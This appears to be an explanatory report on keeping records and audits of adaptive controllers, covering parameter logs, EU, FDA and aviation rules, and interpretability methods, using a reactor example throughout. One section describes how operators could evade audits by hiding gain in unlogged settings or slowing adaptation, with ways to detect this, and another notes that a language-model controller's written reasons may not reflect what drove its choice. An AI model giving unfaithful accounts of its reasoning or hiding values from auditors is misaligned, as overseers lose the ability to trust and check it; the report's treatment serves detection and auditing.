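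A shared format also lets a program check some rules. For instance, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system's log should always contain an approval before the entry for a completed deployment. They built a small software library to show that such logging is practical, but did not study how auditors and regulators would use it, leaving that to future work.

### One gain from alarm to evidence

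Suppose the operator of the chemical reactor declares a permitted range of 1.5 to 5 for its gain, except during the test at the start of each shift, which begins at 0. The lower limit keeps the gain safely above 1, the value below which it cannot hold the reactor. The upper limit keeps it far below 20, where each correction would overshoot. One morning, the temperature sensor becomes noisy and the gain starts to drift:

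| Time | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sensor noise rises, gain is 2.41 | Controller |
| 09:04 | Gain reaches 5.01, monitor freezes adaptation | Monitor |
| 09:06 | Alarm acknowledged | Shift engineer |
| 09:40 | Simulation without the noise keeps the gain at 2.41 | Shift engineer |
| 09:55 | Waiver: reactor may run at a gain of 5.01 until 18:00 | Safety manager |
| 15:30 | New sensor fitted, standard test again ends at 2.41 | Technician |
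| 15:45 | Approval to resume adaptation from 2.41 | Safety manager |

The controller's log would show only that the gain climbed to 5.01, stayed there for more than six hours and then returned to 2.41. With the other entries, an auditor can see that the gain was outside its range, that the safety manager knew this, and that the reactor ran for 51 minutes before anyone approved the waiver. The auditor can also question the waiver by checking the judgement it rests on, that 5.01 is still far below 20, against the reasons given for the range.

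The operator then files these entries with the parameter trace, the simulation and the software version numbers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that an export include the hashes and any signatures, and that the log record who inspected which evidence. They also note that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so the evidence here that noise caused the drift comes from the simulation.

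### A test of approval before action

People reviewed the change to the reactor's gain after it happened. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) tested a stricter arrangement for computer security, in which an AI system recommends a change, such as blocking a device, but other software must authorise it before it takes effect.

The system is always in one of three states: monitor, alert or enforce. A request to change state must include the requester's identity, point to evidence and follow a permitted path. After the change, the software checks that all the security equipment has reached the new state. If any of it has not, the software returns everything to the last valid state, which should take no more than 60 seconds.

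Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scripted scenarios through this procedure and through a baseline that imitated human operators, with cautious, hasty and ordinary versions. Each pair of runs had the same starting state, data, AI recommendation and equipment faults. The equipment was simulated and no real operators took part. The score for each run was the average of four measures:

| Measure | What it assesses | Scripted operators | Governed procedure |
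|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Whether a reader can reconstruct the change of state | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability | Whether the record gives an actor and evidence | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Completeness | Whether the record has all seven required fields | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Rollback | Whether any necessary reversal met the 60-second limit | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Overall | Average of the four | 0.720 | 0.972 |

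The governed procedure scored higher in 26 pairs, the same in nine and lower in one. Where it scored lower, it correctly refused a request from an unauthenticated source but kept no record of the refusal, so an auditor reading the log would not have known about the request. In another scenario, slow equipment stretched the reversal to about 121 seconds, twice the limit. The procedure could detect the delay but not make the equipment respond faster.

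Agbedo and Qu gave the measures equal weight because they had no evidence for any other weighting. They warn that equal weights do not mean the measures are equally important or independent. When they tried other weights, the average advantage of the governed procedure ranged from 0.056, with all the weight on rollback, to 0.500, with all of it on traceability. The measures overlap, so the single unrecorded refusal reduced three of the four to zero. Those three, which all measure record-keeping, account for about 94 percent of the overall advantage.

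The scoring rules also differed between the two procedures, and changing the weights does not fix that. To measure completeness, the researchers scored only the last entry from the governed procedure but averaged all the entries from the scripted operators. They later applied the operators' traceability rule to the governed procedure and no result changed, but they did not align the rules for the other measures. The study is reasonable evidence that software can enforce good records in planned situations, but it provides little evidence of how much real operators would gain from such software.

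### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Several other articles affect how a provider, the company that develops or sells the system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it, should handle the logs. In the text adopted in 2024, they require the following:

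| Article | Requirement | Possible use of parameter records |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | In systems that keep learning, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Finding when such a loop began to move the parameters |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, at least six months | Comparing recent values with older ones |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Showing what the deployer could have noticed |
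| 43(4) | A learning system needs no new assessment for changes that its provider determined and documented in advance | Checking that the changes stayed within the plan |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse performance data after sale | Detecting drift across many installations |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses systems whose decisions affect the data they later learn from, a problem that an ordinary accuracy test may miss. For example, a lending system that rejects everyone from one district collects no repayment data there, so further learning cannot correct the mistake. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives continued learning as a reason to monitor systems after sale.

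The Act does not explicitly require a record of internal parameters. Article 12 refers to events, and it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For any other system, a provider could argue that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is enough.

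This argument is weaker for an adaptive controller. Article 12 also requires the logs to help identify a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the reactor's provider had documented a range of 1.5 to 5, a gain of 5.01 could be a sign of such a change. The log should then at least record when the gain leaves the range. But a single entry might satisfy the law, and an investigator would still lack a record of how the gain reached that value.

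Published interpretations do not settle how much detail is necessary. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, links Article 12 to logs of individual outputs, drift detection and records of training experiments. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* instead calls for more detail about people. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

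The six-month minimum is also short for finding slow drift. A gain that rises by 1 percent a month changes by about 6 percent in six months and 27 percent in two years. Monthly summaries of the gain take very little storage, so an operator can keep them for years even if it deletes the full trace sooner.

### When the EU duties start, and for which controllers

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have EU safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up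 national authorities.

The regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems are high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it only to optimise performance. The same adaptation law might therefore have a safety function in a controller sold to prevent a reactor from overheating, but not in one sold to reduce heating bills.

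For industrial machines, Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require the Commission to transfer the high-risk requirements, including Articles 19 and 72, into the EU's machinery rules. They should apply there by 2 August 2028.

Standards may eventually specify more precisely what to log. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Providers who plan to rely on it need to check whether a final version exists and whether the EU accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

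### Medical devices that change to a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

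Suppose an insulin pump multiplies a calculated dose by an adapting gain, and its plan allows the gain to vary between 0.8 and 1.2 and to change by no more than 0.02 a day. If a patient's record shows a gain of 1.25, the pump has gone outside the plan, and the manufacturer cannot rely on the earlier authorisation for that change. If the gain went from 0.90 to 1.10 overnight, both values are within the range but the change was too fast, and an auditor needs the history to discover this.

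This approach fits occasional updates more easily than continuous adaptation. A manufacturer can test a retrained model before releasing it, but nobody can test each new value of a gain that changes every few minutes. For such a device, the manufacturer would have to test the adaptation law across the whole permitted range in advance, then use the record to check that the device stayed within the tested conditions.

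### Why aviation has been slower

In 2008, Jacklin reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, apart from those based on gain scheduling. Developers of airborne software were expected to follow the DO-178B standard, which DO-178C has since replaced. Jacklin grouped the standard's guidance into 25 topics and judged that six were harder to satisfy for adaptive controllers: performance requirements, detailed software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, development records and the overall plan for certification.

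Performance requirements are hard to set because the usual safety margins assume a fixed controller, and an adaptive one may have changed its gain by the time engineers have calculated the margins. Stability proofs are only partly reassuring, because they depend on a mathematical model of the aircraft that may no longer be valid after damage, and they do not guarantee that the controller will learn fast enough. Jacklin adds that officials may hesitate to rely on a proof that few engineers understand.

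The number of possible parameter combinations limits how much simulation can cover. Testing every combination of five values for each of three parameters takes 125 runs, but with ten parameters it takes almost 10 million. Redundancy is also harder to achieve. Conventional systems can run two independently designed programs and treat a difference between their outputs as a sign of a fault. But two adaptive programs may reach the same result in different ways, so their outputs can differ before then even when both are working properly.

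Parameter logs could help most by documenting a controller's development. Jacklin notes that engineers often tune a controller by trial and error and lose the details of what failed. If they logged every trial, a certifier could see which gains had caused trouble and how close the final settings were to them.

Records from normal flights could not replace assurance in advance. Jacklin says that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, demonstrating such a rate with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

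Jacklin suggests either giving the adaptive controller a narrower task, which makes testing more manageable, or monitoring its condition in flight. Engineers working on NASA's planned X-38 crew return vehicle developed a way to estimate stability margins during flight by adding small movements of the control surfaces. The estimates agreed well with simulations. If a controller logged such a margin with its gains, an auditor would have a more direct measure of safety than the gains alone.

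Regulators have since begun to plan for machine learning, but mainly for systems that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance to models trained in advance and then frozen, and left systems that keep learning in operation for later. The FAA's roadmap of the same year makes a similar distinction. The adaptive controller on the Space Launch System flew without a civil airworthiness certificate because NASA was responsible for approving its own rocket.

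### Secrecy, privacy and paper compliance

Companies may refuse to share parameter records to protect trade secrets. A few gains usually disclose little, but a complete set of network weights may be the company's most valuable product. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to each record, along with a few non-sensitive details. Outsiders can then confirm that the record exists and has not changed. However, they cannot tell from the reference whether a gain stayed in its range, so at least one independent auditor still needs to see the values, perhaps on the company's premises.

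Parameter traces can also contain personal data. The insulin pump's gain reflects how a patient's body responds to insulin, and it remains health information without the patient's name if the operator can still link the record to the patient. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal information, replacing raw content with hashes or summaries, and limiting access to the rest. This protects privacy but makes auditing harder, because nobody can replay a dose from a hash of the glucose reading. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full inputs for a short period and preserve them longer only after an incident. The names of the people who approve changes are personal data too, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs as an excuse to monitor workers.

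Another objection is that operators will produce excellent paperwork without making their systems safer. Jacklin observes that developers seeking certification can write documents to satisfy every guideline, while DO-178B offers no measure of whether the contents are adequate. Detailed records at least make empty approvals easier to detect. If a safety manager approved 200 waivers in a year, refused none and spent less than a minute on each, an auditor has good reason to doubt the reviews. But a regulator without the staff to read the logs will miss such patterns.

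### Keeping the logged values in range

Once leaving a permitted range has consequences, operators have a reason to keep the logged value inside it, whatever the effect on the plant. The easiest way is to widen the range, but the log of approvals would show this. A less obvious way is to move part of the gain into a setting that nobody logs. If the logged gain is 3 and a hidden multiplier doubles the command, the effective gain is 6, which is outside the range. An auditor can discover this by recomputing the commands from the logged gain and comparing them with what the cooling system received. When the reactor is 1 degree too hot, a gain of 3 should give a command of −3, but the record of what the cooling system received would show −6.

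Slowing the adaptation is harder to detect because every logged value is genuine. Suppose the reactor starts 4 degrees too hot with its gain at 0. At the normal adaptation speed, γ = 1, the temperature peaks at 4.1 degrees above target and the gain settles at 5.12, which triggers an alarm. If the operator cuts γ to 0.01, the gain settles at 2.08, well within the range, but the reactor becomes much more dangerous because its temperature peaks at 10.8 degrees above target.

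The operator should log γ as a control variable and obtain approval before changing it. The permitted range for the gain also needs a temperature limit alongside it, so that the operator cannot meet one limit by violating the other. An auditor can add an unannounced test, such as the standard 1-degree disturbance. With γ at 0.01, the gain ends at about 2.00 instead of the usual 2.41, and the temperature rises to 10 degrees above target on the way. The auditor should first run this test in a simulation with the operator's actual settings, because it could cause an accident on the real reactor.

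## How parameter records compare with other forms of transparency

Engineers can also make a learned controller more transparent by giving it a rule that people can read, explaining its choices afterwards, analysing its network, testing it or proving it safe. We can compare these methods with a parameter trace using a single fault at the reactor.

Suppose a trained network with fixed weights now sets the reactor's gain ten times a second. Its inputs are the temperature's deviation from the target, how fast the temperature is changing, and the coolant flow reading. In training, a low flow reading meant weak cooling, so the network learned to raise the gain in response. One night the flow sensor fails and reads zero, although the coolant is flowing normally. The network raises the gain from 3 to 22, and the temperature starts to oscillate. At this gain, each correction overshoots so far that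 every deviation is about a fifth larger than the one before.

The trace shows an investigator that the gain rose before the oscillation began. In a simulation with the gain held at 3, the oscillation disappears, so the high gain caused it. If the log includes the network's inputs, the investigator can rerun the network with the earlier flow reading. The gain is then 3 again, which makes the flow sensor the next thing to check. This analysis requires only a small log, a model of the reactor and permission to run the network, but it explains only one event. The trace does not show what gain the network would set at half the normal flow, or whether some other fault could also produce a gain of 22.

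### Turning the network into a tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. In a tree for the reactor, one branch might set the gain to 22 whenever the flow reading is below 2 litres a second. An investigator who followed that branch would find the cause of the oscillation quickly.

Good trees are hard to train directly, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts them from a trained network with a method called VIPER. The network first controls the plant while a program records each state and the network's action. The program fits a tree to these examples and then lets the tree control the plant, because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. The program records these new states, adds the action the network would have taken in each, and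 fits a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

V(s) is the future reward if the network chooses every action from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the first action is a instead. The weight of a state is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a). If the worst action would cut the future reward from 100 to 10, the weight is 90. If the worst action would cut it only to 98, the weight is 2. On the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to do so.

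Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree played 50 games without a miss. They then used a program to check all permitted starting positions and found that if the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can swing back and forth and fail to reach it in time. The original network did not fail in this case. An investigator who reads a tree while the network runs the plant may therefore find a fault that the network does not have, or miss one that it does. Running the tree itself removes this risk and also makes repairs easier. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, repeated the check and proved that the new version never loses.

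Running the tree instead of the network can reduce performance, though. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree outputs an action. On a simulated swimmer, both scored 355. On a running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. On one version of a lunar-landing task, the tree did better, scoring 233 to the network's 149.

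Ringer and Tokic also shrink the trees. Their program counts how often the policy uses each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the policy again. It accepts the change only if the reward stays above a limit, and records each accepted change with its effect. On another version of the landing task, this cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. However, the policy would rarely use a branch for low coolant flow in ordinary runs, so removing it might not change the average reward. The tree would then no longer contain the rule that made the reactor oscillate.

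Even a correct tree can be hard to read. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches each decision in ten questions but contains 1,023 in total. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in practice because people cannot work through them by hand. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the time to compute one action separately from the size of the whole policy. They compared about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and found that no type offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

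Extracting the tree takes fairly little time. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER took up to eight hours, but training the original network, which an operator would already have, took most of that time. The method also requires a simulator or a plant on which the tree can safely make mistakes, so an outside auditor cannot apply it to a log alone.

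### Policies built on named concepts

Designers can instead divide a controller into two parts. One part answers yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "Is the coolant flow low?", and the other chooses an action from the answers alone. After the fault at the reactor, the log would show that the answer to this question changed from no to yes just before the gain rose. An investigator could change the answer back to no and confirm that the gain returns to 3.

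The answer in the log would also be false, because the flow was normal. A concept has a clearer meaning than a hidden value in a network, but the controller can still get it wrong. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) reports how much such errors matter. On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a policy with three concepts scored 77 out of 100 when the answers were 95 percent accurate. At 85 percent accuracy, scores did not rise above 43.

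The choice of questions matters too. If no question concerns the flow, the controller cannot distinguish normal flow from a blockage and must choose the same gain for both. Raman and colleagues select questions automatically by comparing pairs of states. Two states differ greatly if some action leads to much more reward in one than in the other, and the program looks for a small set of questions that separates such pairs. If the answers are always correct, the loss from using only these questions is at most

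2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest remaining difference between two states with the same answers, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times ε, so it guarantees little in practice. Raman and colleagues also prove that if every concept is sometimes wrong, the errors may fall where they do the most harm, even if they are rare.

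A simulated user then corrected a random half of the concepts. On cart-pole, the reward after correction was 40 percent higher with the paper's selected questions than with any alternative selection, but on a boxing game it was only 0.5 percent higher. Real operators may not recognise which answers are wrong, especially if the operators rely on the same faulty sensor. Engineers also have to choose this design before training the controller, so it does not help with a network already in use.

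### Explanations added afterwards

Investigators can examine an existing network with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. For an image, the software may blur one small area at a time and measure how the output changes. For the reactor, it could change each reading slightly and measure the effect on the gain. The calculation is quick and requires only running the network, though some versions also need its weights.

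This could easily mislead the reactor's investigator. If 22 is the highest gain the network can output, and it outputs 22 for every flow reading below 2 litres a second, a small change to a reading of zero won't change the output. The map would mark the flow reading as irrelevant even though it caused the rise. Replacing the zero with a normal reading would show its effect.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

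Atrey and colleagues then tested explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. This suggests that the agent uses the score to find its way. They altered the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it constant or repeatedly resetting it to zero. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map had correctly suggested that the score mattered, but it could not show how changing the score would affect the agent. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

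More recent methods explain behaviour in other ways. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils the agent's policy into a decision tree and generates a text explanation from it, so any error in the tree can carry over into the text. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lets users ask about an agent's behaviour and shows them demonstrations in response. The investigator could use such a tool to see other occasions when the gain exceeded 20, which would help establish how common the problem is, but would still have to work out the cause.

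### Looking inside the network

Some networks output the command directly, so there is no gain to log. An investigator can still calculate an effective gain by changing the measured temperature slightly. If an extra 0.1 degrees changes the command by −2.2, the effective gain is 22. An operator could log this value during a run to get a parameter trace from a network that has no named parameters.

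In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) applied a similar calculation to learned optimizers. These are recurrent networks that set the change to each weight of another network during training. Their only input is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with that weight. The slope of the optimizer's output against the gradient is therefore an effective learning rate.

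The researchers trained an optimizer for each of four tasks, the largest of which was training a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. On every task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss during training than three standard methods, even though the researchers had tuned each of those methods by trying 2,500 combinations of settings.

To find out how the optimizers worked, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same while the input is constant. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear formula, whose eigenvalues determine how quickly the effect of past gradients fades. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, about 35 percent of a gradient's effect remains after ten steps. This carryover of past gradients is momentum, a standard technique that the optimizers learned without instruction. They also learned to limit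 the effect of very large gradients and to lower the learning rate when gradients were large.

On two tasks, the learning rate followed a schedule even when the gradient was always zero, because the hidden state was still moving towards its fixed point. A controller with memory could likewise raise its gain while its inputs stayed constant. An investigator who changed only the recorded inputs might miss the cause, which would be in the hidden state.

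This kind of analysis requires specialist work as well as the weights, and its results have to be interpreted carefully. In the digit-recognition task, the effective learning rate differed between layers of the network being trained. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, because the optimizer may have responded to something else that varied between layers.

Researchers can test a finding about a controller's hidden values by altering those values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified representations of plans inside a game-playing agent and used them to make the agent follow a different plan. This worked in 56.2 to 98.8 percent of cases, depending on the layer and the type of plan. Control interventions that used representations from untrained probes worked in 4.1 to 33.7 percent of cases.

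*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that relatively little work of this kind has been done on robots. According to *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025), learned optimizers still often rely on opaque internal states. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers cannot test networks with memory on isolated inputs and need whole sequences that the agent might really experience.

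### Tests and proofs

Behavioural testing requires no knowledge of the network's internals. An investigator can feed a copy of the reactor's network every flow reading from normal down to zero and find where the gain jumps. This takes seconds for one input, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more inputs. Testing also gives no direct evidence about conditions that nobody tried. The 50 perfect games of simplified Pong, for example, would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

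A test can also measure the wrong thing. On cart-pole, a tree and its original network both achieved the maximum reward of 200, but Bastani and colleagues report that neither was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, so a controller could earn the maximum while the pole swung back and forth indefinitely.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, and trees make proofs much easier. For each of five states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could move before the Pong tree changed its action. Each calculation took just under three seconds. With a neural network, the same kind of calculation took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish within an hour for the fifth.

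For the whole system of controller and plant, engineers can look for a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the system is safe or stable. One type is the barrier function B. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is at least zero, it must also satisfy

B′ + B ≥ 0

where B′ is its rate of change. This forces B to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

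If the reactor has to stay within 5 degrees of its target, a possible barrier function is B = 25 − x². With the earlier equation x′ = (a − k)x,

B′ + B = 25 + (2(k − a) − 1)x²

Within the 5 degrees, this quantity is never negative as long as the gain k is at least a. With a = 1, a gain of 22 therefore passes the certificate's test, but the real reactor oscillates at that gain. The mathematics is correct for a controller that acts continuously, while the real one acts ten times a second.

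Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, deal with plants whose equations are unknown. They start with two networks trained together, a controller and a barrier function. A monitor checks simulated runs and collects every state that is unsafe or violates a condition on the barrier function. They then retrain both networks on these states.

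They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. For comparison, they also retrained the controller using only the unsafe states, as an engineer might after ordinary testing:

| Controller | Time spent in safe states | Time that B′ + B ≥ 0 held |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on unsafe states | 96.61% | Not reported |
| Retrained on unsafe states and broken conditions | 99.13% | 90.66% |

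At these safety rates, the original controller would spend about seven seconds of a two-minute flight in unsafe states, compared with four after ordinary retraining and one after the full repair. The repaired function is still not a proof, because its condition failed more than 9 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues say the method gives no guarantee and could in principle make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time.

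At the reactor, a monitor of this kind would have raised an alarm when the growing oscillation reached a deviation of about 2.1 degrees, less than half a second before the temperature passed the 5-degree limit. The monitor calculates B′ from successive measurements, so it does not assume that the controller acts continuously. The alarm would not have identified the gain or the flow sensor as the cause.

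### Written reasoning

A language model that acts as a controller can also write down its reasons. In the *Interactive Training 2* demonstrations, for instance, the agent gave a reason for lowering the momentum to 0.90. The training loop used that value, so anyone who replays the run needs it. The written reason, by contrast, is the model's own account of its choice, and it may be incomplete or may not describe what determined the choice. A hash can prove that nobody edited the text later, but it can't prove that the explanation was true.

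Written reasoning can still save an investigator time. If a model controlling the reactor wrote that it was raising the gain because the flow had stopped, the investigator would check the flow sensor first. The investigator can test the stated reason by giving the model the same situation with a normal flow reading, and repeating this many times because a language model's answers may vary. If the model raises the gain as often as it does when the reading shows no flow, the flow was probably not the reason.

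### Whether these aids help people

A correct description of a controller can still be of little use to its reader. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ways to measure usefulness directly. Researchers can show people a situation and an explanation, then ask them to predict the agent's next action. For debugging, researchers can ask them what the agent is trying to achieve over its next few actions.

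*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports two user studies, one of policy summaries (20 people) and one of explanations given in answer to queries (21 people). In the first, each person used both a new type of summary and a simpler one that showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. The new summaries helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinated. The simpler ones could mislead, because the agents' individually most likely sequences may not be the most likely combination. Plotting a controller's gains separately could cause the same mistake.

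Evidence on readable controllers is also incomplete. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations. But Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves in a tree, and they say user studies are still needed.

None of these studies tested parameter traces, so they do not show whether a trace helps engineers find faults faster or predict a controller's behaviour better. A fair experiment would give two groups the same records of a plant and add the gain trace for only one group. It should include faults in which the gain changed but the change had no effect, because the trace might lead people to blame the gain.

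### Combining the methods

The methods answer different questions about the reactor:

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter trace | When did the gain change, and by how much? | The log | The gain may have responded to a fault rather than caused it |
| Decision tree | Which rule leads to a gain of 22? | The network and a simulator | The tree may differ from the network |
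| Named concepts | Which condition led to the action? | A controller designed this way | The recorded answer may be false |
| Saliency map | Which input affects the gain at this moment? | A copy of the network | An important input may seem irrelevant |
| Analysis of internals | How does the network produce the gain? | The weights and specialist work | A correlation may look like a cause |
| Behavioural tests | What gain do other readings produce? | A copy of the network | The fault may lie in an untested condition |
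| Certificate | Can the temperature leave its limits? | A model of the plant, or many monitored runs | The model may be wrong, or a learned certificate may not hold everywhere |
| Written reasoning | What reason did the model give? | The text | The stated reason may not be the real one |

A trace and behavioural tests work well together. The trace shows when the fault occurred, and tests that start from the recorded inputs show which other inputs cause it. In this case, the tests would show that any flow reading below 2 litres a second produces a gain of 22.

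An auditor can also use the trace to check whether a tree reliably explains the network, by running the tree on the recorded inputs and comparing its output with the logged gains. High overall agreement is not enough, because the controller sets its gain 864,000 times a day, and a tree that agrees 99.9 percent of the time still disagrees 864 times. These disagreements last only 86 seconds in total, but they could include the whole fault.

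A proof is more useful when engineers also limit the gain. For the reactor with a = 1 and ten updates a second, any gain between 2 and 19 reduces the deviation by at least a tenth at every step, even if the network changes the gain rapidly within that range. Engineers can restrict the gain to this range without analysing the network, and use the trace to check that the limit works.

The reactor could still change. If a rises to 3, a gain of 2 makes the deviation grow by about 12 percent at each step, even though the trace shows a permitted value. The monitor therefore also needs to check that the measured deviation is shrinking as fast as the proof predicts.
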